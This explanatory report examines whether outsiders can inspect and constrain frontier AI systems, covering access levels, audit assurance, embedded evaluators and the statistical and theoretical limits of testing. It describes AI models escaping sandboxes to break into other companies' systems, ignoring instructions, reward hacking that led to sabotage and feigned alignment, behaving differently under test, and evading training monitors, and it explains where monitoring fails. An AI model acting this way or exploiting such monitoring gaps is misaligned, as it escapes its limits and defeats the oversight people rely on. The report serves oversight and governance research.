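# Can powerful AI systems be inspected well enough to be governed?

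## What it means to inspect and to constrain an AI system

Many proposals for governing advanced AI depend on an outsider, such as a regulator, an auditing firm or a nonprofit laboratory, who can examine an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves, and stop or limit it if necessary. These systems are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build them and mostly decide what anyone else can see. Whether outsiders can do this job depends partly on technical limits, since a model may have abilities that no examination reveals, and partly on politics, since someone must have the right to inspect models and to restrict them.

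### How developers build and use a frontier model

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, which another programmer can read to work out what the software will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers instead build frontier models with deep learning, in which a model learns from examples. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on an example, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer shapes the model by training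 it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so the model the public knows under one product name is in practice one of a family of versions.

The weights don't change when someone uses the model. The input passes through the layers, each of which computes intermediate values called activations, and the model then produces an answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers also add software that lets a model search the web, run programs and keep notes. These tools make the model an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps without a person watching each one. A company may also use unreleased models in its own research and operations, and outsiders know especially little about this internal use.

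Training a model does not produce a list of its abilities. The training code specifies how to adjust the weights, but not what the adjusted weights will do. If a model can find security holes in a web server, that skill is spread across billions of numbers that no person chose. Developers therefore learn what a model can do much as outsiders would, by testing it on tasks. These tests can mislead, because results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the same weights can perform quite differently inside different surrounding software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood" and warns that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Unlike outsiders, though, developers have every version of the model, the training data, the logs, and colleagues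 who remember earlier problems.

### Three things that "inspectable" can mean

Outsiders may be able to measure what a system can do by setting it tasks and scoring the results. They may be able to understand its behaviour by tracing it to the weights and activations, well enough to predict what the system will do in untested situations. Or they may be able to examine how the developer builds, uses and guards the system, including what went into the training, which versions the staff run internally, who watches the logs, and what happens when an alarm goes off.

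A system can do well on one of these counts and badly on the others. In July 2025 an unreleased, experimental model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. Anyone able to mark a proof could measure that ability, but nobody could explain in detail how the model's weights produced the proofs. As with most unreleased models, people outside the company also knew little about how it had trained the model or what else it was using it for. Two people who disagree about whether that model can be inspected could both be right if one means measuring its abilities and the other means explaining them.

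Examining the developer matters because a good deal of the risk lies there. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI systems, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) shows that strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities low-risk, and that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once someone builds it into an agent.

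### The power to look and the power to stop

Inspection power is an outside party's legal or contractual right to examine an AI system or its developer. Constraining power is a right or ability to make a developer change, limit, delay or stop a system. A health inspector who can close a kitchen has both kinds of power, but each also exists without the other.

Since October 2026 a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access" to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has waived its right to block them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The reported rights let METR inspect and publish, but do not include a right to hold back a model's release. The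 arrangement may still have effects, because customers, legislators and Anthropic's own staff can read what METR publishes. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

AI systems can be constrained without being inspected. A government that bans the export of the most advanced chips to a country limits what developers there can train, even if no official has examined any of their models. Such constraints affect harmless and dangerous systems alike, because nobody has checked which are which.

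The power to inspect or constrain an AI system can rest on a statute or a contract, and there are still few statutes in this field. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors and noted that no one was forcing the company to sign them. A developer that grants access voluntarily can grant less next time.

Powers of inspection also differ in reach. Some inspectors are limited to a list of questions, documents or tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which prompted much of the present interest in outside inspection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the one external inquiry into the break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand. Inspectors with open-ended powers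 have no such list. At the upper levels of the auditing scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, for example, auditors would have authority to examine any system, process or decision in the company.

The main argument for giving inspectors open-ended power is that a list written in advance can include only the dangers somebody has already thought of, and perhaps fewer if the developer helps to write it. An inspector who finds a strange entry in a training log on the third day needs to investigate it and anything it leads to, but a list from the first day will not mention it.

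However, unlimited powers may invite abuse. If an official's powers are not listed, there is no clear limit that the official can be seen to exceed. An official free to open any file could harass a company that has fallen out of political favour, or pass its methods to a rival. Private evaluators also pose risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that people who review several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that in an extreme case an evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. They think technical, legal and physical safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably contain these risks.

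Anthropic's terms for METR list what METR may not inspect, rather than what it may. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the main exclusions as customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models. This protects secrets that can be identified in advance while letting METR look for problems nobody foresaw. It does less to address the fear that inspectors will harass the company, which depends on who holds the power to inspect and whether the company can appeal.

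### Levels of access

The usefulness of a right to inspect depends on what the inspector can access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access to the model itself.

With black-box access, an inspector can give the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. More generous access may also include earlier checkpoints, or a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. This is enough to discover many dangerous abilities, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and the results depend on how well the inspector can draw out the model's abilities.

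Grey-box access also lets an inspector see some of the model's activations and the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and train the model further on the inspector's own data. The probabilities help with rare behaviour, because an inspector who can see that a certain answer would come up once in a hundred thousand tries may not have to ask a hundred thousand times. Further training can bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss.

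White-box access lets an inspector examine the whole model, including its activations and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. The inspector can search the activations for signs of lying, or change them while the model is running and observe the effect. This access also gives a dishonest inspector the best chance to reconstruct or steal the model. Working on the developer's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, lowers that risk.

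These labels do not have fixed meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a scheme for investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. That is nearly the reverse of the usage above, so a contract that promises grey-box access should list what it includes. The paper's typical black-box investigator is an external regulator who arrives after an incident and depends on the developer's cooperation for any deeper access.

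Access to records and people is separate from access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study every activation without learning anything about the unreleased models its developer runs internally. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training run as well, including intermediate checkpoints, reward signals, training tasks and the developer's response to warning signs. Interviews are less useful if the company chooses who is interviewed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this complaint, among others, about the terms OpenAI gave Apollo. Inspection is also limited by time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20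 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### How much is enough

No inspection finds everything, so whether a system is inspectable enough depends on what the inspection is for. A workable standard specifies the decision that the inspection will inform and the rate of missed problems that the decision-makers can accept. The decision needs to be specific, such as whether a company may release a model to the public, because "Is this model safe?" is too vague to inspect against.

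The miss rate is the chance that an inspection finds nothing although the problem is there. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that 5% of models have a certain dangerous property, that the inspection misses it 20% of the time, and that it raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 10 of those get through. Of the 950 harmless ones, 855 get through and 95 are held up for nothing. A model that has passed is then dangerous with a probability of 10 in 865, or about 1.2%, against 5% before anyone looked. In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous models, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability is

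*mp* / (*mp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)).

A rate of 1.2% may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a rude email, but it almost certainly is not if the worst outcome is help with a biological weapon, even though the inspection was the same in both cases.

Charnock and colleagues match access to decisions in this spirit. Black-box access with little information might do for a minor update, they suggest, while white-box access with full information suits a model that marks a step-change in ability, or a release that hangs on the result. Brundage and colleagues start from the errors that an audit can and cannot rule out, and define four levels of assurance:

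| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; grey-box access, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
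| High | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They estimated that a limited audit would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged the high level very difficult at best and the very high level infeasible. Evaluators therefore more or less know how to do the kind of audit a government needs to catch carelessness, but not yet the kind it needs to rule out deception.

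Deeper access is also only one way to reduce error. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measures how many samples an auditor needs to decide whether a simple classifier treats two groups too differently. Seeing only the final decisions was enough, but for one classifier it took 191 samples on average, compared with 94 when the auditor saw the scores behind the decisions and 77 with the raw values behind the scores. Goyal and colleagues varied access, number of queries and computing power together, and found that the best mix depends on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating unfairness, but seeing the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For detecting lies by four open-weight language models, access to one layer of activations brought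 most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training data.

Two of those three experiments used small classifiers, and none used a frontier model. The experimenters also knew the right answers, which let Goyal and colleagues calculate their error rates. An inspector at a frontier developer doesn't know the right answers, and has to estimate the miss rate from trials in which someone planted the problem. That estimate assumes that real problems are no harder to find than planted ones.

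## What an inspection would have to cover

Inspectors can find faults only in what they examine, and until recently that was mostly the finished model. Developers let outside evaluators test it through an interface shortly before release, without giving them access to the company's internal systems. But much of what can go wrong happens before the finished model exists or elsewhere in the company.

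### Why testing the finished model is not enough

The public had no access to the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, they were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosted the test answers. An inspection just before the next release would have come too late. The day before it announced the break-in, OpenAI had also disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them.

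Other developers have had similar trouble. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes three incidents at Anthropic in which badly configured tests let internal models reach the internet and enter the production systems of three organisations. A model at Meta compromised another company's systems in much the same way.

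Testing a model also reveals nothing about the developer's controls. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity. But the monitors that read a model's chain of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and questioning the model could not have exposed that gap.

Apollo Research concludes that testing final checkpoints could not have caught incidents like this one. Apollo stood to gain from this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the incidents support the conclusion. Tests before release still matter because they examine the version the public will get, and evaluators can usually run them through an interface.

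### The model and its training

An inspection has to cover the model itself, or it will miss what users or thieves could make the model do. The inspector needs different levels of access for these two threats. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will, such as a version without safety filters and permission to train it further. If evaluators still can't bring out a dangerous ability, ordinary users probably can't either. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and retrain the model at leisure, so inspecting for that threat requires much deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) also asks for white-box access, because a deceptive model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over.

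The training data and reward signals show what the developer taught the model, on purpose or by accident. If the program that grades a model's practice tasks during reinforcement learning has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. In experiments that Charnock and colleagues cite, models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to sabotage work and pretend to agree with the aims of their training.

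Mistakes in the settings can do damage too. Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do. An inspector who had only the finished model would see the harmless-looking reasoning but could not know that training had rewarded it.

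An inspector needs the grading code, the training settings and a random sample of the practice tasks to catch such faults. Charnock and colleagues expect sampling to do developers little commercial harm, since such data is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. Developers check their own training tasks, but Anthropic has not measured how well its checks work and acknowledges that some bad tasks got through. When it tested its training monitors on known reward hacks, they reliably caught about 90%. In a second test, a model could read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the hacks, and about 40% fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard. An outside inspector could test the monitors with their own hacks to form an independent view.

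Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, show how a tendency developed. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An inspector with only the final checkpoint would miss that rise. A rate that rises and then drops sharply is more worrying. The model may have lost the bad tendency or may have learned to stop writing it down, and the final checkpoint may look the same either way. An inspector with earlier checkpoints can at least see when the drop happened and examine what the model was being trained on at the time.

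Developers can offer checkpoints through the same kind of interface as a released model, and evaluators can test them while training continues, so the testing need not delay a release. A cautious developer could start by running the evaluators' tests itself, but the evaluators would then have to trust it to run them properly.

### Ability that comes from outside the model

A developer can make a system more capable without changing the model's weights. It can give the model tools or improve the scaffolding, which is the software that divides a job into steps and restarts failed attempts. It can also let the model use more computation on each task, for instance by reasoning longer or trying many solutions.

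Some invented numbers show how much computation alone might matter. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain server on each attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*k*</sup>.

An inspector who allows five attempts will see the model break into the server about 23% of the time and may well report that the server is fairly safe. Someone who can pay for 50 attempts with the same model will get in about 92% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they seldom are because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain from more attempts would be smaller. Repetition also helps only where success is easy to recognise. A hacker can tell when he has gained access to a server, but someone who generates 50 mostly mediocre essays still has to find the good one.

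The finding "This model cannot do X" is incomplete, because the inspector has shown only that the model could not do X with the tools, scaffolding and amount of computation used in the test. The developer, or a customer building a product on the model, can change any of these the next day.

A laboratory finding can also err in the other direction, because an agent that does well in tests may be of little help in a particular workplace. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, point to a randomised trial by METR in which programmers took longer over their tasks when they used AI tools, although people had expected the opposite. Chen and colleagues also warn that when an agent improves, evaluators find it hard to tell which part caused the improvement. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how much recent progress has come from outside the model. An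 inspector doesn't need that figure and only has to know that parts outside the model can change the result, and then examine the system as people will use it.

Testing whole systems is harder than testing models. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Testing systems is also expensive. A single hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage credits for each of several agents. The inspector needs the system's source code, its list of tools and permissions, and the computation the developer allows per task, as well as notice when any of these change. Charnock and colleagues count wider access to tools and more computation per task among the events that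 should prompt a new review.

### What happens inside the company

Inspections should cover internal use separately because outside testing usually begins with a plan to release a model. A model that its developer never intends to sell may get no outside test, even if it has free access to the company's systems. Models now do much of the work of developing their successors. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A model doing this work could spoil an experiment by altering a few numbers, and a malicious employee could use an unrestricted version for a cyberattack. To look for such problems, an inspector needs a list of every model in use, the tasks and permissions that staff have given each one, and transcripts of what it did.

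An inspection would have to cover the company's monitoring, because an inspector who leaves it out may conclude that a model is under control when nobody is watching it. Monitors meant to catch a misbehaving model can fail at several stages. They may not cover the activity in question, they may cover it but fail to flag the problem, or a later filter may discard the alarm before a person reads it. Even a good alarm can come too late, because many monitors review an agent's actions only afterwards. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the summaries and human review that follow its automatic monitors.

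Testing the monitors requires access to the live system. A developer could build a copy for evaluators to attack from outside, but the evaluators would have trouble confirming that the copy matched a system that changes every week. METR's pilot at Anthropic, for example, revealed a flaw that depended on one setting in the company's infrastructure.

Security controls are supposed to keep working when monitoring fails. They include sandboxes, which are closed environments for running agents, and limits on the websites, files and passwords an agent can access. Anthropic has said it sandboxes only some of its internal agents. An inspector could ask a capable model to try to escape from a working sandbox and record how long the company takes to notice. Charnock and colleagues knew of no such assessment by an outsider as of September 2026. Developers may be reluctant to allow one, because anyone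 who learns where a company's defences are weak could misuse that knowledge.

An inspection would have to cover computing resources, which are easy to overlook. Otherwise, a company could train a model without disclosing it, or an agent could obtain chips that nobody meant to give it and keep working unnoticed. The inspector would calculate how many hours of computing the company's chips could have supplied in a quarter, subtract idle time and declared jobs, and ask about the rest. This requires allocation records, usage logs and a way to confirm the number of chips. METR has found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal computing, so at some companies the first obstacle may be poor records rather than concealment.

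Finally, an inspection has to cover the people who decide whether to train, use and release a system. Otherwise it can miss a case in which the tests correctly raised an alarm and a manager ignored it. Inspectors can learn about these decisions from board minutes, incident reports and records of release decisions, and by attending the meetings. Staff also know things that nobody has written down. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." She objected that none of OpenAI's four assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

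Even with fuller access to people, inspectors could miss things. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are around, or move delicate conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. Inspectors can compare what people say with the logs, but the logs won't include private conversations held in person.

### The GovAI proposal

No outside team has yet examined all of this at one company. Charnock and colleagues propose starting with three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intended). They chose these three because they matter for internal use, look feasible to assess soon and are hard to judge from outside. The alignment work would cover checkpoints and training tasks, and include interviews with researchers about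 whether they expect their methods to hold up over the next three, six and twelve months.

The rest of the proposal consists of seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Main options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring; security controls and permissions; alignment | All three as a minimum, with other areas later |
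| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | A combination, so that evaluators can check one against another |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Scheduled reviews plus event-based ones, where continuous work is not yet possible |
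| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Written terms on all four, agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of a review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body if others fail to act |

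The central rule is that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If they ask for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. Mother Jones quotes a similar standard from METR, which said in October 2026 that independent experiments would ideally be run with an employee's access to code and infrastructure, including the training code.

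Parity is a sensible rule because it uses a benchmark that already exists, so the two sides don't have to argue over every file. But it also gives evaluators the same blind spots as the staff they work beside. Anthropic's staff at first missed the incidents in which its models entered other organisations' systems, and an outsider with the same access might have missed them too. If a company keeps its risk team away from certain projects, evaluators under a parity rule won't see those projects either.

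The case for continuous work is that a company may change its models, tools and monitors several times between two visits. A permanent team can follow a repair until it works, and can start investigating an incident without negotiating a contract. But it can grow too friendly with its hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review its findings. The quarterly report should set out the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not acted on. The developer could remove sensitive details but not merely embarrassing ones, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. Companies and evaluators have since disagreed about who controls publication.

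### The assurance levels of "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues base the scope of an audit on the confidence that an outsider needs. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction, which is a wider range than the GovAI proposal covers at first. They also want auditors to judge the whole company, including its software, its hardware and the way it makes decisions, because they worry about what they call abstraction errors. An auditor makes this kind of error by examining one part carefully and treating the result as a verdict on the whole, for example by concluding from a clean model test that the company has a risk under control.

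The four levels of assurance, from limited to very high, differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and so in how broad a conclusion the audit supports. A limited audit, which corresponds to the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company supplies and supports conclusions mainly about a particular system. A moderate audit supports a broader conclusion about risks across the company. A high-level audit would cover all the relevant systems and processes. Only a very-high-level audit could rule out deception serious enough to matter.

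Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level for frontier AI in general and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Many of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations or would like to, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their enthusiasm for audits is unsurprising. They are more restrained about what audits can deliver, since they considered the two levels that would catch a determined liar to be out of reach.

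The two proposals fit together fairly well. The GovAI paper describes how an inspection team can get and keep access to a company, and the assurance levels describe what the team may then claim. A permanent team with an employee's access might still offer only moderate assurance if it cannot check that the company has shown it every system.

### From access to evidence

When companies began promising access in September 2026, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objected that access is not the same as evidence. An evaluator may have a desk, a laptop and a million transcripts and still be unable to say whether a system is dangerous. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. If a company picks the files an inspector reads, they will look clean whether or not it has something to hide, so reading more of them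 doesn't help.

A random sample is different, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in a share *r* of its tasks, and that a reviewer recognises misbehaviour with probability *d*. The chance of reviewing *n* random transcripts and finding nothing is

(1 − *rd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer never misses it, a sample of 3,000 transcripts will come up clean only 5% of the time. A clean result is then good evidence that the true rate is lower. If the reviewer recognises only half the cases (*d* = 0.5), the same sample comes up clean 22% of the time and the evidence is much weaker. This matters in practice because evaluators now hand much of their reading to AI agents, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, need evaluation themselves. Inspectors can estimate *d* by planting known cases.

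The inspector also needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Apollo Research bases its design for embedded evaluations on this idea: evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's particular claims about safety. "We take safety seriously" is compatible with anything an inspector might find. An inspector can refute "none of our models has tried to deceive us during internal use" with a single transcript, but confirming it requires a large sample, a good reviewer and a complete list of the models.

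OpenAI's first embedded assessments tested this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a broad list of what assessors may receive, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". Apollo was to examine four claims, including that training had not encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and that no model had attempted this in internal use. In December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting the work to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plan. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning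 run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But the complaint's reasoning is sound, because complete access to one training run can support a conclusion about that run but not about whether other models, which the assessors would not have examined, misbehaved in internal use. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. Such a report would be more useful than a reassuring one based on the same material.

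Even good evidence goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The table assumes that the inspector can do this and can draw samples at random.

| Object | Access needed | What an inspector can conclude |
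|---|---|---|
| Finished model | A version without safeguards; further training; white-box access where the model may recognise tests | Which abilities users or thieves could bring out, within the limits of the inspector's own skill and computing power |
| Training data and reward signals | Grading code, training settings, a random sample of tasks | Whether training rewarded cheating or concealment in tasks like those sampled |
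| Checkpoints | Saved copies from the whole run; the developer's own test records | When a tendency appeared, and whether it disappeared suddenly enough to need explaining |
| Tools and surrounding software | Source code, permissions, computation allowed per task | What the system can do as currently set up |
| Internal use | A full list of models in use, their tasks and permissions, and transcripts | Whether unreleased models misbehave more often than a stated rate |
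| Monitoring and security controls | Live monitors and sandboxes, with permission to attack them | What share of planted misbehaviour the company catches or blocks, and how quickly |
| Computing resources | Chip counts, allocation records, usage logs | Whether declared work accounts for the computing used |
| People who decide | Interviews with staff of the inspector's choosing, messages, meetings, board minutes | Whether recorded decisions followed the company's policy and warnings reached someone able to act |

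## What theory says can and cannot be established by inspection

The logic of testing and the mathematics of computation limit what even an inspector with full access to a company can establish, and no contract can remove these limits. Most of them rule out something narrower than inspection as a whole, although people sometimes cite them as proof that inspecting AI is hopeless.

### Presence and absence

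If a model breaks into a server during a test, the inspector knows that it can break into servers. If the model fails, the inspector learns much less. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that results depend on elicitation, and that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

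Their best example comes from hacking. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An inspector who reported 5% as the model's limit would have understated it by a factor of at least 14.

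The same logic applies to bad behaviour. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of testing a model for lying a hundred times. A single lie would show that the model can lie, but if it answered honestly every time, we would know only that it was honest in those hundred cases. The UK government's AI Safety Institute has said it will not designate any system as "safe".

Inspectors can sometimes tell from how a system was built that it lacks a particular ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model, whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. A system may also be so weak that no plausible improvement would make it dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) also uses GPT-2 as an example of this, but predicts that this kind of argument will fail as models improve. A system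 able to automate half of all cognitive work, for instance, would probably have some dangerous abilities.

To assess the risk of people misusing a model, an inspector only needs to bring out more of its abilities than any likely attacker could, not all of them. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, provided that nobody steals the weights, though they think current tests very probably miss important threats. They don't accept it when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at eliciting them. Further training can bring out some hidden abilities, but only where people can supply examples to train on, which they can't do for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

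### How many cases to read

An inspector who can't be certain that a behaviour is absent can still estimate how rare it is. As with the random transcripts, if a model does something harmful in a share *p* of cases and the inspector always recognises it, *n* random cases all come up clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

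If the model misbehaves once in 100,000 cases, an inspector who reads 10,000 has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. To find the number needed for a 95% chance, set (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

That comes to about 300,000 cases. A behaviour ten times rarer would require about 3 million. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would show the original behaviour about 1,000 times a day, so its users could easily encounter behaviour that a diligent inspector had missed.

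The formula assumes that the inspector's cases resemble the ones that matter, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If a secret phrase triggers the harmful behaviour, *p* may be practically zero in ordinary use and 1 for anyone who knows the phrase.

The formula also fails if the model behaves differently when it is watched. Suppose the model misbehaves in a share *p* of real cases but a share *q* of the cases it recognises as tests. Reading test cases then measures *q*. If *q* is zero, the inspector will never see the misbehaviour, however many tests they run. Sampling records of real use helps only if the model behaves the same way when it expects someone to read them.

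### Proving something about every input

If an inspector could prove that a model never misbehaves on any input, sampling would be unnecessary. Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, shows that no general method can do this. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

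*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. An AI model is a program, and never producing a harmful output is a property that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can check every possible model for it. To see why, suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could write a model that runs the checker on its own code, then produces a harmful output if the result is "safe" and only harmless outputs if the result is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about this model, so it could not be perfect.

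This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. For example, one can prove that a program that only prints the word "No" will never print a recipe for poison. The theorem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and then stops, so if the input is *L* bits long, an inspector could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possibilities. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, this would answer the question in theory but is infeasible in practice. An input of 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

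Agents bring back some of the original difficulty. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, notes that even if a model always stops, an agent built on it may never stop, because software can keep feeding the model new inputs. Capping the number of steps ensures that the agent stops.

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start, instead of asking inspectors to find them afterwards. For example, a second program could check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless one. The combined system would then be safe by construction, at least by the checker's standard. Although it is easy to write a checker that tests whether a number lies between 0 and 1, nobody knows how to write one that reliably recognises every answer that would help a poisoner.

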